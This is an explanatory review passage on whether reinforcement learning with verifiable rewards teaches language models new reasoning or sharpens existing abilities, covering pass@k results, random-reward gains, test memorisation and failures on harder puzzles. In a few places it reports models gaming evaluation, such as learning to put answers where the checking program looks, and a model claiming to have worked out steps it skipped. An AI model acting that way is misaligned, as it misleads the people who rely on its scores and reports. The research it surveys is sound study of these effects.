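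Of every 100 attempts, 62.5 earn the reward and 25 of those use the steps, so the steps appear in 40% of rewarded attempts. A model that copied its rewarded attempts would use the steps 40% of the time after one round, 57% after two and 73% after three, which explains the speed of the change. The model had the ability before reinforcement learning, yet the ability meets every test for real reasoning: the running products are right, the model cannot find the answer without them, and the method works on inputs the model has never seen.

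The same process can spread a bad habit. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one geometry problem that the model almost never solved. The rewarded response gave the answer, 40, with no working. Over 58 training steps, the model's average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

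Training on other single problems also helped. The best of ten medium-difficulty problems, used alone, raised MATH-500 accuracy from 64% to 72%, about as much as the full training set of 7,500 problems did. One problem can hardly teach that much mathematics, so most of this gain must have come from abilities the model already had. Results with random rewards, which a later section covers, show this more clearly.

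### Why base models catch up

The best-known evidence for sharpening comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen and Llama base models with versions trained by RLVR and gave both many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

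Two imaginary problems show how this crossover can happen. The base model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, the model solves A in 90% of its attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts (k) | Base model, A | Base model, B | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 76% | 8% | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 94% | 15% | 55% | 50% |
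| 32 | 100% | 48% | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 50% |

The trained model is nearly three times as accurate on the first attempt, but extra attempts hardly help it. The base model needs only seven attempts to overtake it. Training can cause this by making the approach that works on A more likely and other approaches, including the one that B requires, less likely.

Yue and colleagues found signs of this in real models. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, but more had a rate of exactly zero. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The researchers tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and with each one the trained model's success rate on a single attempt stayed more than 40 points below the base model's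 rate with 256 attempts.

By contrast, a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's traces beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while RLVR as currently practised stays within the limits of the base model.

They also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems, and it was similar to the probability it assigned to its own more typical solutions. This evidence is weaker because it covers only two problems and the measure averages over all tokens. Like the distillation loss, it can therefore hide a few improbable but decisive tokens.

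Yue and colleagues' paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and several of the studies below respond to it.

### What pass@k can show

Luck matters more as the number of attempts grows. With AIME's 1,000 possible answers, 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A base model's answers tend to vary more than a trained model's, which gives it more chances to be right by accident. A partly memorized answer is also likely to turn up at least once in 1,024 attempts. When Wen and colleagues counted only attempts with a correct reasoning trace (CoT-Pass@K), the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME however many attempts both had.

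Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read solutions by hand for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one correct derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The AIME sample is too small to outweigh Wen and colleagues' result. But the crossover also appeared in programming, where a model can rarely pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing and recall therefore inflate the base model's results at large k but do not fully explain them.

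The trained model's lead at k = 1 can be misleading too. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) relaxed the rule about where in a response the final answer must appear, and the base model's scores rose on every test. So some of the apparent gain from RLVR comes from learning to put answers where the checking program looks for them.

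Pass@k also cannot distinguish an ability that a model has lost from one that has become rare. If the trained model in the example solved B once in 1,000 attempts, its pass@256 on B would be only 23%. A high pass@256 has limited practical value, because someone still has to pick out a correct attempt.

### Learning when to use a skill

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild a trained model's behaviour inside its base model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity down into recurring patterns, to sort the trained model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that pushes the model towards writing such a step.

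In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the text. Wherever the two models would produce different next tokens, the program uses the trained model's activity to identify which kind of step that model is about to take, then adds the matching direction to the base model's activity. The table shows the results for three trained models with 32 billion weights, all built on the same base model. The base model's scores differ slightly because it was tested more than once.

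| How the trained model learned | GSM8K: base | Hybrid | Trained | MATH-500: base | Hybrid | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| Distillation | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% |

Across four models trained with RLVR and three mathematics tests, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the improvement while steering only 5% to 12% of tokens. For four distilled models, it recovered 11%. Choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery for two of the RLVR models from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and using random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RLVR mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation changes the skills themselves. Their conclusion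 about distillation agrees with the result Yue and colleagues got using entirely different methods.

The average of 76% somewhat overstates the hybrid's performance. For the two larger RLVR models, the hybrid recovered only 49% to 60% of the improvement on the two harder tests. The rest could be new skill or something the method fails to capture. Venhoff and colleagues say the same uncertainty applies to the low figure for distilled models.

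The hybrid also needs the trained model to select what to do at each step, and that selection may be the hard part. A student who has learned every algebra technique but can't tell which one to use on a problem will fail the exam. If RLVR teaches that judgment, it teaches something substantial, even though the model had each technique before training.

### An error signal that stayed flat

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for internal changes in OLMo-2-1B, an open model with one billion weights, at 13 checkpoints of its reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, the model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, so there was no crossover.

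The researchers then planted errors in correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number or swapping one operation for another, and trained probes to detect them from the model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes for altered numbers scored between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, with no clear trend. Scores for two other kinds of error were similarly flat. To show that the method could detect change, they trained another probe to tell early checkpoints from late ones. It scored 0.93 at the final answer but close to chance at the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changes what the model outputs rather than how it represents errors in its reasoning.

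The title claims much more than the study shows. The study covers one small model doing school arithmetic, with a gain of 3.3 points. The first checkpoint comes after 200 training steps, so any earlier change would be missed. The error signal also had little room to grow, since probes at the best layer averaged 0.983 in a follow-up with more data. The rise in pass@256 is only about three of 128 problems.

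A flat internal signal is also compatible with real improvement, because a model can learn to act on information it already has. Reinforcement learning made Kou and colleagues' OLMo-3 write "wait" after more of the planted errors. Better detection could explain this, but so could a stronger response to the same internal signal.

### Problems that become solvable

Chen and colleagues dispute what Yue and colleagues infer from falling pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a small increase in p raises it at the rate

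k(1 − p)^(k−1)

During RLVR, the model typically makes eight attempts at each training problem. If one succeeds, the natural estimate of p is 1/8, which puts pass@256 so close to 100% that further training on the problem cannot noticeably raise it. Further training can still narrow the range of solutions the model tries, which may lower pass@256 on other problems. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. On this view, pass@256 would tend to fall even if the model were also learning to solve new problems.

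They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs (passes through the data). By the end, the model solved 64% of the training problems at least seven times out of eight, up from 16%. On two harder tests, the last 15 epochs raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

To check whether the trained model had gained new abilities despite this decline, the researchers tracked 976 problems from three tests. The base model had failed all 256 attempts on 265 of them and had solved the other 711 at least once. The last two columns show how many gains involved repeated successes by the trained model and how many losses involved repeated successes by the base model.

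| Change from the base model | Problems | At least two successes | At least five successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained by epoch 2 | 70 of 265 | 27 | 3 |
| Gained by epoch 20 | 38 of 265 | 17 | 3 |
| Lost by epoch 20 | 152 of 711 | 91 | 32 |

Many of the gains could be due to chance. If training had not changed the model's success rate on a problem, and the model succeeded once in the combined 512 attempts, that success would fall in the later batch half the time. Five successes would all fall there 3% of the time, but only three of the 70 early gains had five or more. Another 256 attempts by the base model would show how many of the 265 problems become "solvable" without training. The losses are better supported, since the base model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times.

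Chen and colleagues also trained a version only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. They take this as evidence of new ability. However, that version never received a reward for a correct solution. It only learned to avoid its failed attempts, and it may have solved more problems because it tried a wider range of approaches.

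Their full method concentrates training on problems with few or no successes. It kept pass@256 at or above the base model's level on all four tests, while ordinary GRPO reduced it from 96.2% to 93.0% on MATH-500. The only large gain was on AIME 2025, where the number of problems solved rose from 16 to 19 out of 30. The study is therefore good evidence that RLVR need not narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but weaker evidence that RLVR extends it.

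### Thirteen new features

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports changes inside a model during training. The researchers saved 29 checkpoints while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, and used a sparse autoencoder to follow 24,576 features, or patterns of internal activity. They scored each feature by how strongly and selectively it responded to words associated with reasoning. Thirteen features scored near zero at the first checkpoints and clearly above zero at the end. The researchers present these thirteen as evidence that RLVR creates reasoning behaviours the base model lacks.

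The study interprets four of these features, and their descriptions suggest something more modest. One feature responds to the phrase "The final answer is" followed by a box, which is a matter of layout. The others respond to the openings of structured steps, such as "Identify the condition", to "we can write" before a new equation, and to words such as "test", "using" and "start". A model might develop such features by learning to plan its solutions or by learning to write like a textbook. To tell which, an experimenter could suppress the features and see whether the model makes more mistakes.

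The autoencoder's training may also have favoured this result. The researchers trained it on the final checkpoint, so it was bound to learn patterns common at the end of training and may describe the early model's activity less well. A fairer test would train it on activity from the whole run.

### Combining known functions

The strongest evidence for new ability comes from an experiment that controlled what the model knew beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring characters, and func_15 puts each character in angle quotation marks. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives «a»«b», and the opposite order gives «a»«a»«b».

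The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does by fine-tuning it on correct worked examples. They then hid the definitions and applied reinforcement learning (GRPO) with a reward for the right final string. One version was trained on single functions (Level 1) and another on pairs (Level 2). They tested the model on functions from the first stage that had not been used in reinforcement learning.

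Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on anything longer. Reinforcement learning on pairs raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although the model had never trained on chains that long. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same pairs improved accuracy on chains of three by less than one percentage point, so exposure to the problems was not enough to produce the larger gain.

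The model still had much to learn about combining functions. If it applied each function correctly 90% of the time and always in the right order, it would solve 73% of three-function problems.

Sharpening could still explain this gain, because the starting accuracy was 5% and training may have amplified a rare success, as it did with the running products. Yuan and colleagues use pass@k to argue against this explanation. On the longer chains, the untrained model scored close to zero even with many attempts, and reinforcement learning raised pass@k substantially. On easier problems, the two models' results converged as the number of attempts grew, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Yuan and colleagues therefore argue that tests of mixed difficulty can hide new skills, because a base model that already solves most of the problems has little room to improve.

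The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. Yuan and colleagues count a reliable way of combining old skills as a new skill, whereas Venhoff and colleagues might describe the same change as learning when to use each one. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate at each step to 95%, the model will solve it 36% of the time. If each model gets 256 attempts, the problem would almost certainly count as newly solvable, even though the base model could already take every step.

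## Why did random rewards raise mathematics scores?

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO several times on the same questions, changing only the reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and its score rose even when the reward was random. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the gain cannot have come from feedback on the mathematics.

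| Reward | What earned it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the known answer | +29.1 |
| Majority answer | Matching the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Matching a common answer that was wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Unlike random rewards, rewards for matching wrong answers still give the model some information, because many of those answers are close to the right one and the model has to produce a readable answer to match them. Changing the chance of a random reward from 50% to 70%, 30% or 0.1% affected how fast scores improved but did not prevent the improvement.

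On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The effect was also mostly absent outside the Qwen family. Two OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards, and random or wrong-answer rewards left most Llama models no better or worse.

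### A style that happened to work

Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model had no way to run it. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, then wrote the program's output itself. The output, 10.816653826391969, was correct, and the model gave the exact answer, 3√13. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without.

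After training with random rewards, 95.6% of answers contained code. If answers with code and answers without it had each stayed as accurate as before, the increase in code use alone would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain. Other habits probably contributed too, since a reward for not repeating text also raised the model's scores.

Prompts could produce much of the improvement without any training. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose to 64.4%. One prompt of Latin placeholder text raised it to 68.8%, though other irrelevant prompts did not always help. The Python opening cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so a training method that encourages code probably would not help every model.

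These results suggest that the starting score of 49.4% understated what the model could do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and found that most of them reported starting scores well below those in official or standardised evaluations. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that one cause was the official chat template, the fixed text that surrounds each question. It sharply lowered the base model's accuracy, and much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model had without the template.

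### How a coin toss can push in one direction

Poor prompting explains why the model had room to improve, but not how random rewards improved it. GRPO's advantages average to zero, so with a random reward the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability should cancel over time. Shao and colleagues propose that a safeguard called clipping keeps them from canceling.

After the model writes a batch of attempts, the program updates the weights several times using the same batch. For each token, it computes the ratio ρ of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the attempt. With A as the advantage, the program then tries to increase

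min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the permitted range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, the program stops encouraging a token once its probability has risen by 20%, and stops discouraging it once its probability has fallen by 20%. Random rewards then have these effects:

| Change in the token's probability | Upward pushes | Downward pushes | Average push |
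|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen by more than 20% | Continue | Stop | Up |
| Within 20% | Continue | Continue | None |
| Risen by more than 20% | Stop | Continue | Down |

Clipping therefore pulls a token back towards its old probability, but the effect is uneven because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. A token that starts at 2% is pushed down, on average, once it passes 2.4%. A token that starts at 85% never meets that downward push, because it would first have to reach 102%. Over many updates, likely tokens can gain at the expense of unlikely ones, which in Qwen2.5-Math would favour code.

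When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved scores. This result supports clipping as the cause less strongly than it appears to, because two of their three ways of removing it also cut the number of updates to an eighth, and the third made training so erratic that some runs reached high scores anyway. The 2025 version of the paper leaves the exact mechanism open, whereas the 2026 revision attributes the improvement to clipping.

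*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the upper clipping limit makes a model's outputs less varied and the lower limit makes them more varied, so the overall effect depends on both. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the clipping bias is too small to act as a learning signal and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family, which it attributes to the strength of the starting model. An accurate model writes fewer wrong attempts, so random rewards go to fewer of them. That explains why random rewards would harm a strong model less, but it is less clear why they would improve it.

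### Did the model remember the test?

Wu and colleagues agree that clipping favours likely tokens, but think those tokens were memorised answers. They gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, a higher score than it got on the full questions with Shao and colleagues' prompt. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly.

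A related model, Qwen2.5-7B, was given even less of a question, only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It generated the rest of the question, which asks how many values of n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. This is strong evidence that the training data contained the test questions, and it makes MATH-500 a poor measure of what these models learn from reinforcement learning.

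To remove the influence of memory, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes. The answers often had long decimals that the model almost never matched exactly, so the correct reward depended on how close its answer a was to the true value b:

r = 1 − 0.5·min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5·min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on 300 others, separately for expressions with five and ten steps. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve the model. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined its performance.

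Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination caused the earlier gains. Their experiment shows that random rewards did not teach the model to do long calculations, but the experiment also changed the type of problem when it removed memorised questions. A long arithmetic expression may offer few choices of method, so a shift towards a better style would not help much. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which it could not have done by recalling stored answers.

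### A memory shortcut inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memory retrieval inside the trained model. They first measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity on the correct answers to MATH-500 questions fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the questions, rose. In a Llama model, both rose. The researchers interpret the difference as a sign that Qwen was taking a shortcut from the question to a stored answer.

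They traced this shortcut mainly to layers 18 to 20 of the network. On MATH-500 questions they classed as leaked, the trained model scored 98% and the base model 78%. Restoring the original weights in part of these layers lowered the trained model's score to 86%, removing more than half of the gain. The same change had no effect on its score on LiveMathBench.

A more selective test suggests a smaller role for the shortcut. Yan and colleagues built a detector for signs of leakage and weakened the shortcut only when the detector found them. Of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model answered correctly only after training, the detector flagged 79, and weakening the shortcut made 19 answers wrong. It flagged no questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. The shortcut therefore seems real, but this test links only about 15% of the new correct answers to it. The other new correct answers may depend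 on memory stored elsewhere, as the researchers suggest, or on something other than memory.

Yan and colleagues' way of choosing leaked questions assumes part of their conclusion. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a better style of solution would produce the same change. They also used Minerva as a contaminated test, although Wu and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each question, it could complete the rest for only one of the 272. On LiveMathBench, the small gain came from the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues attribute that gain to better formatting and existing abilities, not to memory.

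### Random rewards as a measuring tool

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to measure how easily a model can improve without being told which answers are right. They took 37 checkpoints from the original training of OLMo-2-7B and trained each further on newly generated school word problems, with either correct or random rewards.

An early checkpoint, saved after 34 billion tokens, gained less than one point from either correct or random rewards. By the end of the main training stage, at 3,896 billion tokens, the model still solved only 2.5% of the problems. Training that checkpoint with correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, while random rewards added 4.3. The next stage used more carefully selected and task-focused data. Five billion tokens into that stage, the model solved 13.5% of the problems, and random rewards added 26.8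 points on average. Half of the eight runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%.

The model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because the researchers generated the problems themselves. It could still have learned the method beforehand, since the new data included similar school problems. The effect was also unstable across the 12 checkpoints from this later stage. The average change with random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. This instability may help explain why Shao and colleagues saw no such gain in OLMo2, though they also used different problems.

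To test what the improvement depends on, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints, one from the end of the main stage and one from early in the next stage, on identical attempts with identical random rewards. Depending on which checkpoint had written the attempts, the later one gained 4.5 or 13.7 points on average, and the earlier one gained 0.6 or 2.9. The quality of the attempts therefore cannot fully explain why some models benefit more than others.

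In the other experiment, the researchers replaced every training question with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%. Neither version of the training included a maths problem, so the successful runs probably made the model better at using a method it already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change could be superficial, such as a more reliable way of choosing the next token.

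They also show mathematically that random pushes can change a model's average behaviour even when the pushes average zero. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) from the "let me check" example illustrates this. A model with z = −2 uses a good method 12% of the time. Raising z by 2 increases this to 50%, and lowering it by 2 reduces it to 2%, so the two outcomes average 26%. If the model already used the method 88% of the time, the same pushes would reduce the average to 74%. Such noise could help a rare method in some runs, which fits the scattered OLMo results. It does not readily explain why the share of Qwen's answers containing code rose from 65% to over 95%, so clipping or some other bias may still be needed to account for that rise.

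### Controls for claims about reasoning

*Checking the Checkers* says the cause is unsettled, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. The explanations are also compatible, since a poor prompt could have lowered the starting score and training could then have raised it by encouraging the model both to write code and to recall memorised answers.

The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at ICML in 2026 recommends testing several model families and including a run with uninformative rewards as a control. On MATH-500, correct rewards raised scores by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did. A study without that control could have credited the whole gain to feedback on the answers. Correct rewards did have an additional effect, as Qwen's use of code rose at first and then declined as its accuracy without code improved.

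Researchers also need problems written or generated after the model's training, a starting score measured with a suitable prompt, and several runs of each condition. At Mao and colleagues' most responsive checkpoint, half of the runs scored well below the best ones, so the best runs alone would have made the method look more dependable than it was. Testing other model families can also change the conclusion. Shao and colleagues repeated a published method that trains a model on a single problem, and found that it consistently improved Qwen models but often did not improve others.

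## Does the learned reasoning carry over to harder and unfamiliar problems?

A model rewarded for correct answers can learn a sound method for the problems it practises on, but it may stop using that method when a problem is longer or takes an unfamiliar form. Yuan and colleagues' model could combine functions in longer chains than it had trained on, but a closely related experiment from November 2026 had the opposite result.

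### A method that disappeared on harder problems

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a model the code of a function that changes a string of digits, along with an output, and asked for several different inputs that would produce that output. This task requires reasoning backward, similar to solving an equation or tracing a bug.

One of their functions adds the first and last digits of the input and writes the remainder after division by 5. It then writes each middle digit's remainder after division by 5 and drops the last digit. The model had to find three inputs that give 424331344.

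A model can derive the answer by working backwards. The output has nine digits, so the input has ten. The second output digit is 2, so the second input digit must be 2 or 7. The third must be 4 or 9, and so on. The first and last digits must add up to 4, 9 or 14. The inputs 0243313444, 1243313443 and 2243313442 all work.

A model can also enumerate by writing a complete ten-digit string, running the function on it, and trying another if the output is wrong. Only 5,120 of the ten billion possible strings are right, or about one in two million, so enumeration is hopeless here.

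The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 18 functions, each of which can give the same output for different inputs. The training problems had outputs of four to six digits and asked for two inputs. On six new functions under the same conditions, the model reached about 90% accuracy. It derived its answers in 85% of traces, according to a language model that classified the traces and agreed with human labels on 96 of 100.

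Accuracy stayed above 80% when the problems required three to six inputs instead of two. But the share of derivations fell below half in three harder tests: outputs of six to ten digits, longer outputs combined with more answers, and functions that change the length of the string. On the length-changing functions, which include the example above, accuracy fell to 6%. In most failures, the model kept enumerating until it reached the token limit. The model had a sound method and had been rewarded for using it, so neither a lack of ability nor a trick that fooled the checker explains the failure.

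Pang and Wang then trained another copy on an equal mixture of the original problems and problems with exactly one right answer. One of the added functions, for example, reverses the digits and adds 1 to each. The added problems resemble the tests less than the original ones do, because the tests require several answers, but the share of derivations still nearly doubled on the length-changing functions. Two repeat runs gave similar results.

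| Run | Accuracy, original training | Accuracy, mixed training | Derivations, original training | Derivations, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6.0% | 25.2% | 48.0% | 91.6% |
| Repeat 1 | 5.7% | 21.6% | 46.0% | 95.1% |
| Repeat 2 | 4.1% | 18.3% | 50.8% | 93.2% |

Greater variety in training does not explain the improvement, since adding more functions with several answers did not produce it. But even with mixed training, the model was right only about a fifth of the time, although it derived its answers in more than 90% of traces. A trace counts as a derivation unless the model mostly guesses complete strings, so a derivation can contain incorrect steps.

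A version trained on three one-answer problems for every original problem derived its answers most often, but made more mistakes in the derivations. In one problem, the function keeps a running total of the input digits and, after each digit, writes the last digit of the total's square. The target output was 119641. The model worked out the early totals, wrote that it would find the last three "similarly", and then gave 102864 and 926844 as answers without working those totals out. For both, the function's output matches the first three digits of the target and then goes wrong.

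### Why one-answer problems might help

Pang and Wang's explanation depends on how many candidates a step rules out. In the ten-digit example, one string in 5⁹ is correct, so finding a correct string takes log₂(5⁹), or about 20.9, bits of information. Deriving a middle digit narrows it from ten options to two, which provides log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits. Nine such steps are enough, counting the first and last digits together as one. A wrong guess at the whole string rules out only one of ten billion strings, so it provides almost no information.

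An outcome reward can favour informative steps without checking them. Let p_t be the model's chance of success after it has written t tokens. The next token changes that chance by

Δp_t = p_{t+1} − p_t

When the only reward comes at the end, this change, Δp_t, equals the token's true advantage. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, but the effects of the other tokens cancel over many attempts, so on average training changes each token's probability in proportion to its Δp_t. A derived digit raises the chance of success considerably, while another wrong guess hardly changes it. When only one answer is right, guesses almost never succeed, which widens the gap between deriving and guessing.

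This applies the slope formula for "let me check" to each token, and it has the same limits. It can explain why mixed training produced more derivation, but not why the original model stopped deriving when the strings got longer.

If the explanation is right, other ways of making guesses less rewarding should also encourage derivation. Pang and Wang cut the token limit from about 8,000 to 5,000 in one run and banned certain digits from the answers in another. Both runs produced more derivation on the harder problems, though neither matched the mixed training in overall accuracy.

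A probe suggests that the original model chose its method too early. Before the model began its trace, the probe could predict whether the model would derive or enumerate, and did so better than a control with shuffled labels. After mixed training, the probe could predict this only once the model had gone over the function in its trace. However, the original model had already processed the code in the prompt, so its early choice may still have taken the function into account.

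Mixed training also helped a little with ordinary mathematics. Average accuracy on six tests was 35.1% before training, 35.9% after the original training and 39.8% after mixed training, although some of these tests have only 30 or 40 problems. In one problem, the task is to find every base b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The model with mixed training rewrote 97, which is 9b + 7 in base b, as 9(b + 7) − 56. It then used the fact that b + 7 must divide 56 to find both bases, 21 and 49. The model with the original training checked only the divisors of 7 and missed 21.

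The researchers chose a base model that would show the effect. After the same kind of training, Llama-3.1-8B reached only 27% on familiar problems. Qwen3-4B reached 98% after 20 steps, which left little to study. The experiment therefore shows that RLVR can teach a sound method that does not carry over, but it does not show how often this happens in stronger models.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

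The best-known claim that reasoning models fail on harder problems came from Apple in June, in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four puzzles whose size could be varied. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river, and rearranging stacks of blocks. A program checked every move.

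Reasoning models did better than comparable models without reasoning on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle did not help. Claude made around 100 correct moves on a ten-disk tower, yet went wrong after about four moves in a river crossing that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river puzzles are rare on the internet, which would mean performance depended on familiarity as well as difficulty.

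Critics soon found faults in Apple's design. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, pointed out that river crossings with six or more pairs and a three-person boat have no solution. Apple had counted every response to them as a failure. Lawsen also estimated that listing the moves for 12 or 13 disks would use up the 64,000 tokens allowed. When he asked instead for a program that solves the 15-disk tower, the models mostly succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

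Apple's revised paper drops the impossible river puzzles and all towers above 12 disks. It also replies that the collapse began at seven or eight disks, and at three pairs in the river puzzle, well below the disputed sizes. The reply is convincing on this point, and Lawsen accepts that most models failed before they ran out of space. He argues that they deliberately cut their answers short, citing an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. His program test is weaker evidence because a model could have memorised a Tower of Hanoi program, which is a standard textbook example.

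A sudden collapse is also less revealing than it looks, because small errors accumulate. A tower of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If every move is right with the same probability, the chance of a perfect solution falls steeply:

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions at 99% per move | Perfect solutions at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
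| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model could therefore apply the right algorithm throughout and still appear to collapse. But a constant error rate per move does not explain all of Apple's results. On eight-disk towers, the first mistake usually came around move 40. A model that made mistakes at that rate on every tower would solve fewer than half of the five-disk ones, but Claude solved nearly all of them. Its error rate per move seems to have risen as the puzzle grew. *LEAD* (2026) could help explain why, because it gives models the best strategy and has them report the position after every move, which separates choosing the wrong move from losing track of the disks.

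Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, repeated Apple's approach with nine puzzles and six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Accuracy again dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%. They had expected accuracy to decline gradually with genuine reasoning and collapse with pattern matching, but the table shows why a collapse alone cannot distinguish the two.

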